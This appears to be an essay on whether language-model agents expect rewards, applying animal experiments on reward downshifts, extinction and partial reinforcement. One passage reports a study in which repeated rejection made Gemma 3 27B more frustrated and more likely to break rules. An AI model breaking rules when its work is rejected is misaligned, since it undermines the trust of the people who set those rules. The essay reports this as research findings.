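# Testing reward expectancy in language-model agents with reward-downshift and extinction experiments

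## What would it mean for a language-model agent to expect a reward?

For about a century, animal psychologists have studied how animals react when a reward shrinks or stops, and have used those reactions as evidence that the animal expected something better. Researchers can run much the same procedures on software agents built from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Suppose an agent does a series of small coding tasks and earns 32 credits for each of the first twelve, but only 4 for the thirteenth. Its work on the fourteenth is shorter and sloppier. The agent may have read the smaller number and matched its effort to it. Or twelve payments of 32 may have led it to expect another, so that it registered the 4 as a shortfall. Both explanations predict less effort after the cut, so observing less effort isn't enough to tell which is correct.

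### Agent, context and reward

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes text, such as a command to run a program. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result, as text, to what the model reads before it writes again. The tools can be very simple, so a model that repeatedly picks option A or B and reads the reward for each choice is also a language-model agent. A model's context is the text it can read while it produces its next output.

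A rat that has run for sugar carries the history of its rewards in its brain. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds to any given text. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) notes that retraining is costly enough that most developers deploy their agents with the weights frozen. Twelve rewards then add twelve lines of text to the agent's context but leave the model unchanged. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) write the agent's behaviour as π(a | q, C), the probability of taking action a given the task q and the context C. Each round adds one attempt and one reward to C while the weights stay the same, so past rewards can affect behaviour only through C.

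If the agent has an expectancy, the model works it out from the text each time it produces an output. This can count as expecting, even though it seems unlike an animal's expectation, because the concept doesn't specify where the information must be stored. It also makes controlled comparisons easier, because an experimenter can give two copies of one model histories that differ only in twelve reward amounts. The main complication is external memory. Anthropic describes agents that save notes to files and read them later, and agents that replace a long history with a summary. A note that "early tasks gave high rewards" is a different record from twelve separate rewards, so a clean test would switch such features off and fit inside a single context.

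Reward needs more care than it does with rats. For an animal, a reward is an outcome that it will work for. Credits are not food, and labelling a number "reward" does not make it one. For an agent, a reward is a stated outcome, such as credits, that an experimenter has shown to change the agent's choices or effort. The check could be as plain as offering two equally hard tasks, one for 32 credits and one for 4, and swapping their positions from trial to trial. If the agent picks at random, cutting its credits tests nothing. (Reinforcement learning, a training method, also uses the word "reward", for scores that alter a model's weights. The credits here alter only the text.)

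The evidence that numbers in a context can work as rewards is mixed. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models a numerical score after each response and put all earlier responses and scores into the next prompt. Response quality rose as the record grew, and they concluded that the models were learning from reward. Kwon and colleagues tested the same kind of set-up on coding problems and a text-based science game, keeping the model's earlier attempts but inverting, randomising or removing the scores. Random and missing scores gave nearly the same improvement as true ones, and even with inverted scores the model did well above its level with no history. In a further test on six models, a history with true scores helped in 147 of 360 pairings of model and problem, but true scores beat both random and inverted ones in only 14 of those 147.

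So a rise in performance does not show that the scores caused it. But they tested only small and mid-range models, none known to exceed 100 billion parameters, and their result does not hold for every task. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 70B predicted another learner's moves through a grid better with true rewards in the record than with random ones. An experimenter therefore has to check whether credits affect an agent's behavior on the task at hand.

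### Four conditions for an expectancy

An expectancy, in the sense that matters for these tests, is a state that meets four conditions:

1. Outcomes that the agent has experienced give rise to it.
2. It represents a particular coming reward, such as 32 credits for the next task.
3. Some process in the agent compares it with the reward that arrives.
4. The difference between the two changes what the agent does.

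Behaviour can depend on history without meeting this standard. If an agent's instructions promise 32 credits per task and it reduces its effort when it receives only 4, it may well be comparing the payment with a represented amount, but that amount came from a promise rather than experience.

Habit is harder to distinguish from expectation. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes how a situation can either trigger a response directly or call up an expected outcome that guides the response. Twelve highly rewarded tasks might strengthen a habit of working hard and leave no representation of how large the rewards were. Animals do seem to use expected outcomes. They learn faster when each correct response earns its own kind of reward than when all earn the same kind. *The Differential Outcomes Effect in Pigeons (Columba livia)* reports the usual explanation, that the animal anticipates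 a specific reward and uses the anticipation as an extra cue.

Persistence in a language model is weak evidence that the model represents an expected reward. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave older models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI a long run of choices between two options that were rewarded equally often. The models nearly always began with the option labelled X. When the settings allowed little randomness, they switched after only 3 to 9 per cent of unrewarded choices. A preference for the first label would produce this without any represented reward, and so would a tendency to repeat whatever the context already contains. The result doesn't count against an expectancy either, because a model that has learned that X often goes unrewarded has no reason to switch after one more unrewarded choice.

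The comparison is the condition that behaviour can most easily seem to meet. Imagine an agent whose effort simply follows a running average V of its pay. After each payment r, the average moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

With V settled at 32 and α at a quarter, a run of 4-credit payments lowers the average to 25, then 19.75, then about 15.8, and so on towards 4. The bracketed term r − V is a reward prediction error, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) defines as the difference between expected and experienced value. At the first 4-credit payment it is 4 − 32, or −28. But the same rule can be rewritten as (1 − α)V + αr, a weighted average that involves no comparison. A gradual decline in effort therefore fits an agent that registers a shortfall and one that only averages equally well. The average cannot fall below 4,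 however, so if the agent's effort drops lower than that of a copy that has earned 4 credits from the start, something besides current or average pay is affecting it. The shortfall is an obvious candidate, though a model imitating descriptions of disappointed people might show the same drop.

A reward prediction error also differs from surprisal, which measures how improbable a token (a word or piece of a word) is. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) defines surprisal as the negative logarithm of a token's probability given the tokens before it. If twelve payment messages give the amount as "32" and the next gives it as "thirty-two", the new wording is improbable, but the reward prediction error is zero because the amount is the same.

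The last condition, that the difference changes behaviour, rules out an agent that remarks on the low payment but carries on exactly as it would have done otherwise. The condition also helps to interpret another experiment by Kwon and colleagues. They showed a model ten of its earlier programs for a problem, without scores, and the share of new programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3 to 34.3 per cent. The share was 30.5 per cent when the programs had their true scores attached, and still about 27 per cent when every program was marked as a complete failure. Seeing its earlier programs therefore had a large effect on what the model did, while the scores had a small effect in the sensible direction. This shows some sensitivity to past rewards, but gives no evidence that the model predicted the next reward or reacted when a prediction failed.

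### Four claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of disappointed or frustrated AI agents tend to slide between four claims:

1. The agent's behaviour depends on its past rewards.
2. The agent has an expectancy of reward.
3. A violated expectancy puts the agent in an aversive state.
4. The agent feels that state.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence. Behaviour can depend on past rewards without an expectancy, as in the running-average example. An agent can also expect a reward and get less than it expected without being distressed. Psychologists hold that in mammals an unexpected loss or reduction of reward produces an aversive state called frustrative nonreward, but goldfish tend to adjust to a smaller reward gradually and show little sign of this state.

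In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) distinguishes being in an aversive state from feeling it. A state has functional valence if it plays the causal role that pleasant or unpleasant states play in thought and action, whether or not anyone experiences it. Williams argues that experiments so far have not separated functional valence in language models from preferences, judgements that something is bad, the attribution of feelings to somebody, or role-play. The coding agent could prefer 32 credits to 4, judge the cut unfair and write a glum sentence in the character of a helpful assistant without being in any aversive state.

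A study can provide evidence about an aversive state without testing whether the agent expected a reward. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that repeatedly rejecting the answers of Google's model Gemma 3 27B raised its measured frustration and made it more likely to break rules. They set aside the question of moral status and compared rejection with neutral replies. Testing whether expectation played a part would require comparing rejection after a run of successes with rejection from the start.

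The animal procedures supply that kind of comparison, so they mainly provide evidence about whether the agent has an expectancy. They provide less evidence about whether a violated expectancy is aversive, and they cannot directly show that the agent feels anything.

The expectancy claim still matters to the argument that frustration could harm an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents have wellbeing and need not be conscious to have it. They draw partly on the theory that it is good for a subject to get what it desires. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, defends the Frustration View, on which an unsatisfied desire is bad for the one who has it. On these views, an agent that wants 32 credits and gets 4 could be worse off even if it feels nothing.

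Heathwood and the psychologists use "frustration" in different senses. For Heathwood, a desire is frustrated whenever the world fails to match it, even if the subject never notices and never expected otherwise. For the psychologists, frustration is a state caused by an unexpected loss, so it requires an expectancy. An expectancy is only indirect evidence for the argument from desire, since an agent could expect a reward that it does not want. But it would show that the agent has a state directed at a specific future reward, and that this state alters its behaviour when reality fails to match it. It would then be harder to dismiss claims about what the agent wants as loose descriptions of its text.

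Some philosophers reject the argument before this point. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues, in reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that the leading theories of wellbeing do not imply that current AI systems have it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, holds that welfare requires sentience, the capacity to feel. If Veit is right, clearly demonstrating that an agent expects a reward would not establish that it can be harmed, because we would also need to show that it can feel.

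### The three procedures

In extinction, the experimenter stops giving a reward that used to follow a response and records how the responding declines. Psychologists also call the decline itself extinction. In partial reinforcement, the experimenter rewards the response only some of the time before extinction begins. Responses trained this way usually persist longer after the rewards stop than responses that were rewarded every time, a result known as the partial-reinforcement extinction effect.

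In a test for successive negative contrast, the experimenter reduces the reward without stopping it. An unshifted control group receives the smaller reward throughout, and contrast occurs if the other subjects respond less after the cut than the control group does. The coding agent would show contrast if it did worse work for 4 credits than a copy of the same model that had never earned more.

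## What does a sudden cut in reward show about an animal's expectations?

In 1928 the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let rhesus monkeys watch him put food under one of two cups. A screen then kept them from the cups briefly before they chose one and ate what they found. On some trials he put down a piece of banana and secretly swapped it for a lettuce leaf. The monkeys normally ate lettuce, though they liked banana much better. Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, reports that after a swap they often refused the lettuce and behaved aggressively towards the experimenter, and that they also began searching.

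The monkeys refused a food that they would otherwise eat, which suggests that they had the banana in mind. But they had seen it moments earlier, so the experiment is weak evidence about expectations built up from past rewards. Elliott tested those expectations in the same year by letting rats run through a maze for bran mash, then switching the reward to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* (Riemer, Thompson and Burman, 2018) describes how the rats slowed down and entered more blind alleys. They also ran more slowly than a second group that had found sunflower seeds on every trial.

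In 1942 Crespi got the same result by changing the amount of food instead of the kind. Rats that were switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly down a straight runway than rats that had always received the small reward. A rat runs before it reaches the food, so its speed on the first trial with less food cannot reflect the cut. Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, puts the peak difference in speed at around four to six trials after the cut. Crespi called the result a "depression effect" and compared it to human disappointment, according to Davies, Nicol and Radford (2015), in *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology of chickens*.

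### The drinking test and its control group

Most research on the causes of contrast now measures drinking instead of running. In the standard test, a rat gets five minutes a day with a 32 per cent sucrose solution for ten days, then with a 4 per cent solution for five days. A control group gets the 4 per cent solution on all fifteen days. The experimenter counts licks or measures the time spent licking. Contrast occurs if the shifted rats lick less than the controls over the last five days.

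Without the controls, a fall in licking between day ten and day eleven would show only that the rats could tell the two solutions apart. Daniel sets out what comparing the groups can reveal:

- If the shifted rats match the controls at once, they may simply be responding to the current reward.
- If they stay above the controls for a while and drift down, a habit that the larger reward built up may be wearing off.
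- If they drop below the controls, neither explanation works, because a leftover habit would hold their licking up.

Researchers sometimes skip this comparison. Daniel gives the example of Casaril and colleagues, who reported contrast in mice after a cut from 12 to 2 per cent sucrose because the mice drank less than before. Daniel judged from the published graphs that these mice had drunk more than mice that had always had 2 per cent.

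A finding of no contrast also needs checking. If the two groups behave alike both before and after the cut, Papini calls it a null result, because the animals may never have distinguished the rewards. If the groups differed before the cut and the shifted animals then adjust without dropping below the controls, the result is reversed contrast. Papini also uses that term for animals that stay at their old level, on the assumption that they would eventually come down.

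### Contrast and reversed contrast in the same rats

A single animal can show both patterns at once. Sastre, Lin and Reilly (2005), in *Failure to Obtain Instrumental Successive Negative Contrast in Tasks that Support Consummatory Successive Negative Contrast*, trained hungry rats to run down a runway to a drinking spout. "Instrumental" behaviour obtains a reward, and "consummatory" behaviour consumes it. Eight rats earned a sugar solution of about 34 per cent, and nine earned one of about 4 per cent. Each rat made six runs per session and had 30 seconds at the spout after each run. After six sessions, all the rats got the weaker solution.

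Before the cut, the eight rats on the strong solution ran faster than the controls. Afterwards they slowed only to the controls' pace, which is reversed contrast, but their licking fell below the controls' level for two sessions and recovered in the third. An experimenter who had measured only running would have concluded that the cut did not disturb the rats.

Sastre and colleagues suspected that other behaviour had masked an effect on running. In a related experiment, rats had to lick an empty spout five times to get access to the sugar. In the first session after the cut, the shifted rats tasted the weak solution and then returned to the empty spout. They licked it 168 times on average while the sugar was still available, compared with about twice for the controls. Rats that drank less licked the empty spout more (a correlation of −0.89). In the runway, the experimenters noticed shifted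 rats heading back towards the start but did not measure this.

The type of reward may matter too. Rats slow to below the controls' pace when an experimenter cuts the number of food pellets at the end of a runway, but usually not when the experimenter cuts the concentration of a sugar solution. Papini calls this one of the most puzzling results in the field and suggests that rats may have trouble anticipating a particular sweetness. Unlike a rat at the spout, which can taste the solution, a rat in the runway has to remember how sweet it was. On either explanation, the rats registered the cut but their running didn't show it. A lack of contrast in one measure is therefore weak evidence that an animal had no expectancy.

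### Differences between species

Dogs, opossums, human babies and several other mammals have shown contrast. Outside the mammals, results vary:

| Animals | Cut in reward | Behaviour compared with unshifted controls | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlings | Mealworms to turkey crumbs | Ate less, and switched between feeders more | Papini |
| Pigeons | 15 food pellets to 1 | Pecking adjusted without falling below | Papini |
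| Chickens | Plain feed to feed flavoured with orange oil | Approached food gradually more slowly; no contrast in approach or eating | Davies and colleagues |
| Toads | 1,280 seconds of access to water to 80 | Running and water uptake adjusted without falling below | Papini |
| Goldfish | Larger or better reward to smaller or worse | Gradual adjustment, or none | Papini |

In 1975 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed that results like those from goldfish marked an evolutionary transition, and that different vertebrates need different theories of learning. The starlings do not fit a simple division between mammals and other vertebrates, and neither do honey bees. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* cites experiments in which bees showed contrast after a cut in feeder quality.

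Unlike most bird studies, the starling experiment changed the kind of food instead of the amount, and it measured eating. The groups did not differ on another measure, how often the birds probed the cup that used to hold mealworms. Davies and colleagues took this into account in their study of 32 hens by changing the quality of the feed and recording both approach and eating, but they still found no contrast. The hens did react to the cut. They immediately ate less, and their heart rates rose.

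Animals that show no contrast may still have expectations. Pigeons show no contrast after a cut in pellets, but they seem to anticipate specific rewards in other experiments.

Results also conflict among mammals. Daniel gave each of 64 mice one of four sucrose solutions for ten days, then cut the two stronger ones, 32 and 16 per cent, to 4 or 2 per cent. No shifted group drank reliably less than its controls, and the shifted mice drank more on the only two days with a significant difference. Daniel also knew of at least three unpublished failures from other laboratories. An earlier experiment did find contrast in mice, but the bottles stayed in the cage for one to three hours and the effect lasted only one trial. Daniel concludes that mice are a poor choice for this research. But his own experiment is a weak test of whether mice form expectancies. They drank similar amounts of all four solutions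 before the cut, so the stronger ones may not have been much better rewards for them.

### Can contrast occur without an expectancy?

Thorndike's law of effect explains how reward changes behavior without appealing to expectancy. It holds that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and that a larger reward strengthens it more. After a cut, the connection weakens to the level the smaller reward can support. This predicts reversed contrast, and Davies and colleagues think it fits the gradual slowing of their hens. It cannot explain contrast, because the weakening should stop at the level of the controls.

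Generalization decrement is a more serious alternative explanation. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* explains that a response learned under one set of stimuli may weaken under another, and may weaken more as the two sets differ more. A rat that has drunk 32 per cent sucrose for ten days has learned to drink when there is a very sweet taste. On day eleven that taste is gone, and the rat may drink less for the same reason it might drink less in an unfamiliar cage. Nothing has changed for the controls, so the shifted rats could drink less than the controls without having expected anything.

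If unfamiliarity caused contrast, contrast should fade as rats get used to both solutions. In *Repeated successive contrast in consummatory behavior with repeated shifts in sucrose concentration*, Flaherty, Becker and Checke (1983) switched rats between 32 and 4 per cent sucrose on alternate days, and contrast did not weaken over nine cuts. A change of taste should also reduce drinking whether the concentration rises or falls, but over the first three increases the switched rats licked more of the 32 per cent solution than rats that always had it.

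Generalization decrement may still affect running. Flaherty and colleagues cite a runway study in which contrast appeared after the first cut in food pellets but not after the second. In another, it appeared after the first two cuts but not the next four.

The results from the alternating rats are also evidence against a simple kind of expectancy, in which a rat expects the running average from the coding-agent example. With α at a quarter and a starting value of 32, the first cut to 4 would bring a shortfall of 28. As the rewards went on alternating, the average would settle at 20 just before each cut, and the shortfall would shrink to 16. Contrast should have shrunk too, but it didn't. Flaherty and colleagues inferred that the expected reward quickly reset to its highest value each time the rats got the strong solution again.

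An expectancy is therefore the best remaining explanation of contrast in drinking. The rat has learned what the spout usually provides, and it licks less when the weak solution falls short of that. Papini adds that rats' behavior after a cut depends more on the ratio of the new reward to the old one than on the absolute amounts, which makes sense if rats compare the two rewards.

### Is the loss aversive?

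Abram Amsel, Charles Flaherty and Mauricio Papini all thought emotion played a role in contrast. In Amsel's theory, an animal that gets less than it expected enters an aversive state called primary frustration. Later, cues from the place where this happened bring on an anticipatory form, secondary frustration, which makes the animal avoid the place. Amsel also used this theory to explain persistence after partial reward. Flaherty thought the animal first detects the shortfall and searches for the missing reward, and becomes stressed only when the search fails.

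Several kinds of evidence suggest that rats find the loss aversive. They work to escape a place where a reward has shrunk or disappeared. A cut from 32 to 4 per cent sucrose raises their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone above those of unshifted controls. Injecting corticosterone just after rats first encounter the weak solution prolongs the drop in drinking. The injection does not do this after a cut from 8 to 4 per cent, which suggests that a small loss may not cause distress.

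Rats also take more of drugs that reduce anxiety after a cut in reward. Manzo and colleagues gave rats two hours of access to water and either alcohol or chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, after each session of drinking sucrose solution. Intake of both drugs rose after the sucrose fell from 32 to 4 per cent, but not in rats that had always had 4 per cent. A change in eating habits does not easily explain this, because the extra intake came after the session and involved a different substance.

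The timing of drug effects supports Flaherty's version. Alcohol and chlordiazepoxide reduce contrast if the rat receives them before its second day with the weak solution, but usually not if it receives them before its first. Anxiety therefore seems to contribute little to the initial drop in licking and more to the suppression on the following day. Barbiturates don't fit this pattern, since they reduce contrast on either day.

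In experiments with repeated cycles of reward cuts, anti-anxiety drugs eventually began to reduce contrast even on the first day of a new cut. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion by Flaherty and colleagues, made in 1983, that repeated cuts might become less upsetting, with contrast continuing for "more cognitive than emotional" reasons.

An expectation can also reduce drinking without any sign of distress. In tests of anticipatory negative contrast, a rat gets 4 per cent sucrose every day and, shortly afterwards, 32 per cent. It comes to drink less of the first solution than a rat that gets 4 per cent both times. The rat has learned that something better is coming, and nothing violates that expectation. Papini reports that neither anti-anxiety drugs nor corticosterone measurably alters this effect. Kawasaki and colleagues temporarily inactivated part of the amygdala, a brain region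 involved in fear, and found that this weakened successive contrast but not anticipatory contrast. Both tests use the same solutions and reduce drinking, so the amount a rat drinks is not enough to tell whether it is in an aversive state.

Searching could also explain why an animal eats less after a cut, without any role for frustration. An animal that finds less food than it expected might do well to look elsewhere, which leaves less time for eating. Riemer and colleagues tested 18 pet dogs with four boards of hidden food, once with the less preferred food throughout and once with a switch from the preferred food to the less preferred one. After the switch, the dogs moved between boards more often than in the unshifted condition. They ate just as much, and they were no slower to approach the first board on the next trial, although secondary frustration should have slowed them. The dogs had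 only two trials with the better food and two after the switch, which may have been too few for frustration to develop. But Riemer and colleagues also describe studies in which rats and starlings ate less after a cut and still did not avoid the place where it had happened.

### A forager that expects good conditions to return

In 2013 John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston published a mathematical model in which contrast is the best policy for a forager, whatever the forager feels. The University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past* summarises the reasoning. Standard theory assumed that an animal knows how its environment changes, so its best response to current conditions should not depend on past ones. The model drops that assumption, which makes past conditions useful evidence about the future.

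A simplified example shows how this produces contrast. Suppose an hour of foraging brings in 8 items of food on a rich day and 1 on a poor day. Foraging also uses energy and exposes the animal to predators, so the animal does better to put off an hour of foraging if it will bring in more on a later day.

1. Two animals face the same poor day. One has had a long run of rich days and the other a long run of poor ones.
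2. If both knew that half of all poor days are followed by rich ones, each would expect an hour's foraging tomorrow to bring in 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 items. Their histories would make no difference.
3. They don't know this, so they have to judge from experience. Say that the first animal puts the chance of a rich day tomorrow at 90 per cent and the second puts it at 10 per cent.
4. The first animal expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 items for an hour's work tomorrow. The second expects 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7.
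5. An hour's work today brings each of them 1 item. The first animal gains a lot by resting and foraging tomorrow. The second gains little by waiting and still has to eat, so it keeps working.

The animal used to rich conditions therefore works less than the one used to poor conditions, which is the pattern Crespi found. In Fawcett's description, the first animal treats the bad spell as a temporary "blip". The model also predicts that an animal should work harder after a sudden improvement than one that has had rich conditions all along.

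An experiment with gerbils fits that prediction. In *Past experiences and future expectations generate context-dependent costs of foraging* (2014), researchers reduced the food in most patches of an enclosure and later restored it. The gerbils then spent more time foraging, and harvested more, than they had before the cut, although the food supply was the same. They had also had more practice by then, which may have contributed to the increase.

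The model could also explain why contrast survived nine cuts in the alternating rats. The strong solution came back every other day for them, so each drop was temporary. But the model explains running better than drinking. Licking takes little effort, and a hungry rat with sugar in front of it has little to gain by waiting. In the runway experiment by Sastre and colleagues, the rats showed contrast in licking but not in running, which is more laborious. An effort-saving policy would suggest the opposite. When Flaherty and colleagues tested rats in a large open box after a cut, the shifted rats also moved about and reared up against the walls more than the controls, which looks more like searching than waiting for better times.

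Saving effort and searching both depend on an expectation formed from past rewards. The forager in the model compares the reward available now with the reward it expects later, and the searching rat compares the weak solution with the strong one it has learned to expect. Neither comparison has to be unpleasant to affect behaviour. Frustration could have evolved because it makes rats give up on a poor source of food, so the model doesn't rule it out. But the evidence for frustration in rats comes from the hormone and drug findings and the attempts to escape. Contrast alone can show that an animal expected a better reward without showing that the shortfall frustrated it.

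## What do partial reward and extinction add?

After a cut in sucrose, an experimenter can compare a rat with one that has always had the weaker solution. Extinction doesn't allow that comparison, because the matching control would be an animal that has never earned a reward for the response. That animal would hardly respond, so no other animal could respond less. In extinction, evidence about expectancy has to come from how long an animal keeps responding and what else it does when the reward fails to arrive.

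### How responding declines

When rewards stop, responding sometimes rises before it falls, which psychologists call an extinction burst. *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) reports large bursts in pigeons that had earned grain by pecking a key. The birds may have pecked more partly because they had more time to peck. Each rewarded peck had given them three seconds of access to the grain, and those breaks ended when the rewards stopped.

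The decline can also reverse. Cazares, in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, taught mice to freeze at a tone by following it with a shock, then played the tone without shocks on three days. The freezing faded, but the mice froze more 30 days after the last session than two days after it. This is called spontaneous recovery, and it also happens when an animal has learned to expect food. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) attributes it to unrewarded trials becoming harder to recall as time passes. Because the old response can return, extinction seems to add new learning that competes with the old learning rather than erasing it.

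### Fewer rewards, more persistence

The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys described the partial-reinforcement extinction effect in 1939. Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, measured its size in rats. In one experiment, a 10-second cue was followed by a reward on a third of trials and a 30-second cue was followed by a reward every time, so both cues brought one reward per 30 seconds of cue time. After the rewards stopped, the rats took about three times as many trials to begin giving up on the partially rewarded cue as on the always-rewarded one. When only a fifth of the trials had been rewarded, they took about five times as many.

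People show the effect too, but it can be small. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), people chose repeatedly between a promoted option and an alternative. Partial reward made them choose the promoted option less often during training and more often in extinction, but the increase was much smaller than the decrease. In a second experiment, partial reward increased choices of the promoted option overall only when the alternative was unattractive.

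The results fitted a model in which people pick whatever paid best on similar past occasions, with similarity defined by the last four outcomes. If an option used to pay on a random half of trials, one in 16 stretches of four trials was a run of four failures, and half of those runs were followed immediately by a reward. After four failures in extinction, someone trained on that option has therefore seen it pay after similar runs, unlike someone whose choices always paid.

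The effect is hard to explain with any theory in which each reward strengthens a response and each failure weakens it. To see why, take the running average from the coding-agent example, and suppose one agent earns 32 credits for every task while a copy earns 32 for a random half of its tasks and nothing for the rest. Their averages are about 32 and 16. Once payment stops, each unpaid task cuts the average by a quarter, so the first agent's average falls to 24, 18 and 13.5 while the copy's falls to 12, 9 and 6.75. If effort followed average pay, the half-paid copy would always be closer to giving up, but the partially rewarded rats persisted longer than the rats rewarded every time.

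*Resistance to Extinction*, a textbook chapter, reports that when rewards have come every time, either larger rewards or a longer history of rewards can, surprisingly, lead to faster extinction.

### Learning to carry on after failure

Amsel's explanation extends the theory of frustration described earlier. In *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"*, Amsel treats anticipated frustration as a response that an animal learns in the way Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal. Persistence then develops in four stages:

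1. A rat finds food at the end of a runway often enough to expect it.
2. When the food is missing, the rat becomes frustrated.
3. The runway itself begins to make the rat anticipate frustration, which discourages running.
4. The rat runs anyway and sometimes finds food, so anticipated frustration becomes a cue for approach.

In extinction, both partially and continuously rewarded rats become frustrated. The partially rewarded rats have learned to run while frustrated, but for the continuously rewarded rats, frustration is a new reason to stop.

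Some evidence links partial reward to milder distress. Manzo and colleagues found that rats drank more alcohol after losing a reward, but this increase was smaller or absent in rats that had previously received partial reward.

John Capaldi's sequential theory explains persistence in extinction by memory rather than frustration. When a rat finds nothing on one trial and food on the next, it still remembers the failure as it finds the food, so the memory of failure comes to signal reward. During extinction the rat has that same memory on every trial, so it keeps running. A rat that has always found food has had no chance to learn this association.

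The two theories are hard to separate when trials follow each other closely. *Avian Emotions* notes that with gaps of a few seconds or minutes, a trace of the last outcome can carry over into the next trial and control behaviour without any emotional memory. (A language-model agent can read every earlier trial in its context, so it has this kind of carry-over throughout.)

Memory seems to matter over longer periods too. In the 2022 experiments on delayed extinction, a wait between training and extinction weakened the effect of partial reward in rats. The researchers concluded that the rats had become worse at retrieving memories of the unrewarded trials.

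### Working out that the reward has stopped

Inference alone can also produce the effect, because a failure is more informative if failures used to be rare. *Affective–associative two-process theory* traces a version of this idea to Gallistel and Gibbon and to Nevin, who explained persistence by the number of expected rewards that did not arrive.

Suppose rewards used to come on 95 per cent of trials, and an animal begins with odds of 1 to 99 that they have stopped for good. An unrewarded trial is certain if rewards have stopped and has a 5 per cent chance if they haven't, so each one multiplies the odds by 20. The odds are 20 to 99 after one unrewarded trial and 400 to 99, or about four to one, after two.

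If rewards used to come on half of the trials, each failure only doubles the odds. After six failures they are 64 to 99, and the seventh brings them to 128 to 99. The same method gives the numbers for lower rates:

| Trials that used to bring a reward | Each failure multiplies the odds by | Failures needed before stopping is the likelier hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 20 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 7 |
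| One in three | 1.5 | 12 |
| One in five | 1.25 | 21 |

The last two rows use the reward rates from Chan and Harris. The calculation predicts that a rat rewarded on one trial in five will persist about 1.75 times as long as a rat rewarded on one in three, close to the five-to-three ratio they found. The comparison with continuous reward fits less well, because an animal that fully trusted a cue would give up after a single failure, making the gap far larger than threefold. The numbers match if the rat treats an always-rewarded cue as about 70 per cent reliable, because it then needs four failures before giving up. That is low for a cue that has never failed, though a rat may also take a few trials to change its behaviour after noticing that the rewards have stopped.

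Chan and Harris's numbers do not show whether rats count failed trials or track time without reward, because three 10-second cues last as long as one 30-second cue. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a thesis from the University of Sydney, found that the number of extinction trials was the main influence.

An animal that makes this inference has an expectancy, because it compares each outcome with a learned chance of reward, but it isn't necessarily frustrated.

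### Changing the order of the trials

The theories make different predictions when an experimenter changes the order of rewards but not their number. In Capaldi's theory, unrewarded trials build persistence only if a reward follows them, and long runs of unrewarded trials should build more persistence than short ones. If all the rewarded trials came first, the rat would never learn that reward follows unrewarded trials.

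Amsel's theory puts more weight on what the rat already expects. Unrewarded trials at the very start of training should have little effect, because a rat that doesn't yet expect food can't be frustrated by its absence. Later unrewarded trials can build persistence if the rat keeps running and sometimes finds food.

For an animal making inferences, the order of trials matters if it makes rewards predictable. Suppose the animal has learned that food comes on every third trial. It learns nothing when the first two trials of each set go unrewarded, because it expected that. If food has come on 95 per cent of the trials when it was due, the animal can infer that food has stopped after two missing rewards, on the sixth trial. With the same share of rewards in random order, it would need about 12 trials.

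Justin Harris and colleagues at the University of Sydney have tested these predictions in rats, and some of their results fit Capaldi's theory. In *The sequencing of trials during partial reinforcement affects subsequent extinction*, Harris found the effect after training with long runs of unrewarded trials but not after training with short ones. But interrupting the long runs with rewarded trials of another cue made no difference. By Capaldi's account, it should have disrupted the rats' memory of an unbroken run of unrewarded trials.

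Jiao and Harris (2024), in *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, tested more directly whether rats that learn a sequence show the effect. They gave rats a single fixed sequence of rewarded and unrewarded trials. Contrary to Capaldi's theory, rats in the condition where they learned the sequence showed no extra persistence in extinction, while other rats showed extra persistence without having learned it.

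Those rats might have been tracking time instead of the order of trials. Wilcher and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in four groups and found that rats used time intervals to predict the reward. Only the groups that could not predict the reward showed the partial-reinforcement effect. This fits the inference account, because the absence of a reward is more informative to an animal that was sure of getting one. The result does not rule out Amsel's theory, since a rat that knows a trial will go unrewarded has no reason to be frustrated by it. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that persistence depends on learning sequences of unrewarded trials.

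### Persistence tied to one cue

In 1999 Robert Rescorla found the effect within individual pigeons. Each bird saw a continuously rewarded cue and a partially rewarded cue in the same sessions, and in extinction it kept responding longer to the partially rewarded one. This is hard to explain with either Amsel's or Capaldi's theory, because every extinction trial ends without reward, so frustration or the memory of nonreward should keep a bird pecking whichever cue it sees. Other researchers have since replicated the result in rats.

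Seitz and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no expectancy. They suggest that each unrewarded peck strengthens an inhibitory link between the cue and pecking, separate from the link that rewards build up. The strength of the inhibitory link, *I*, grows according to this rule:

I ← I + α(1 − I)

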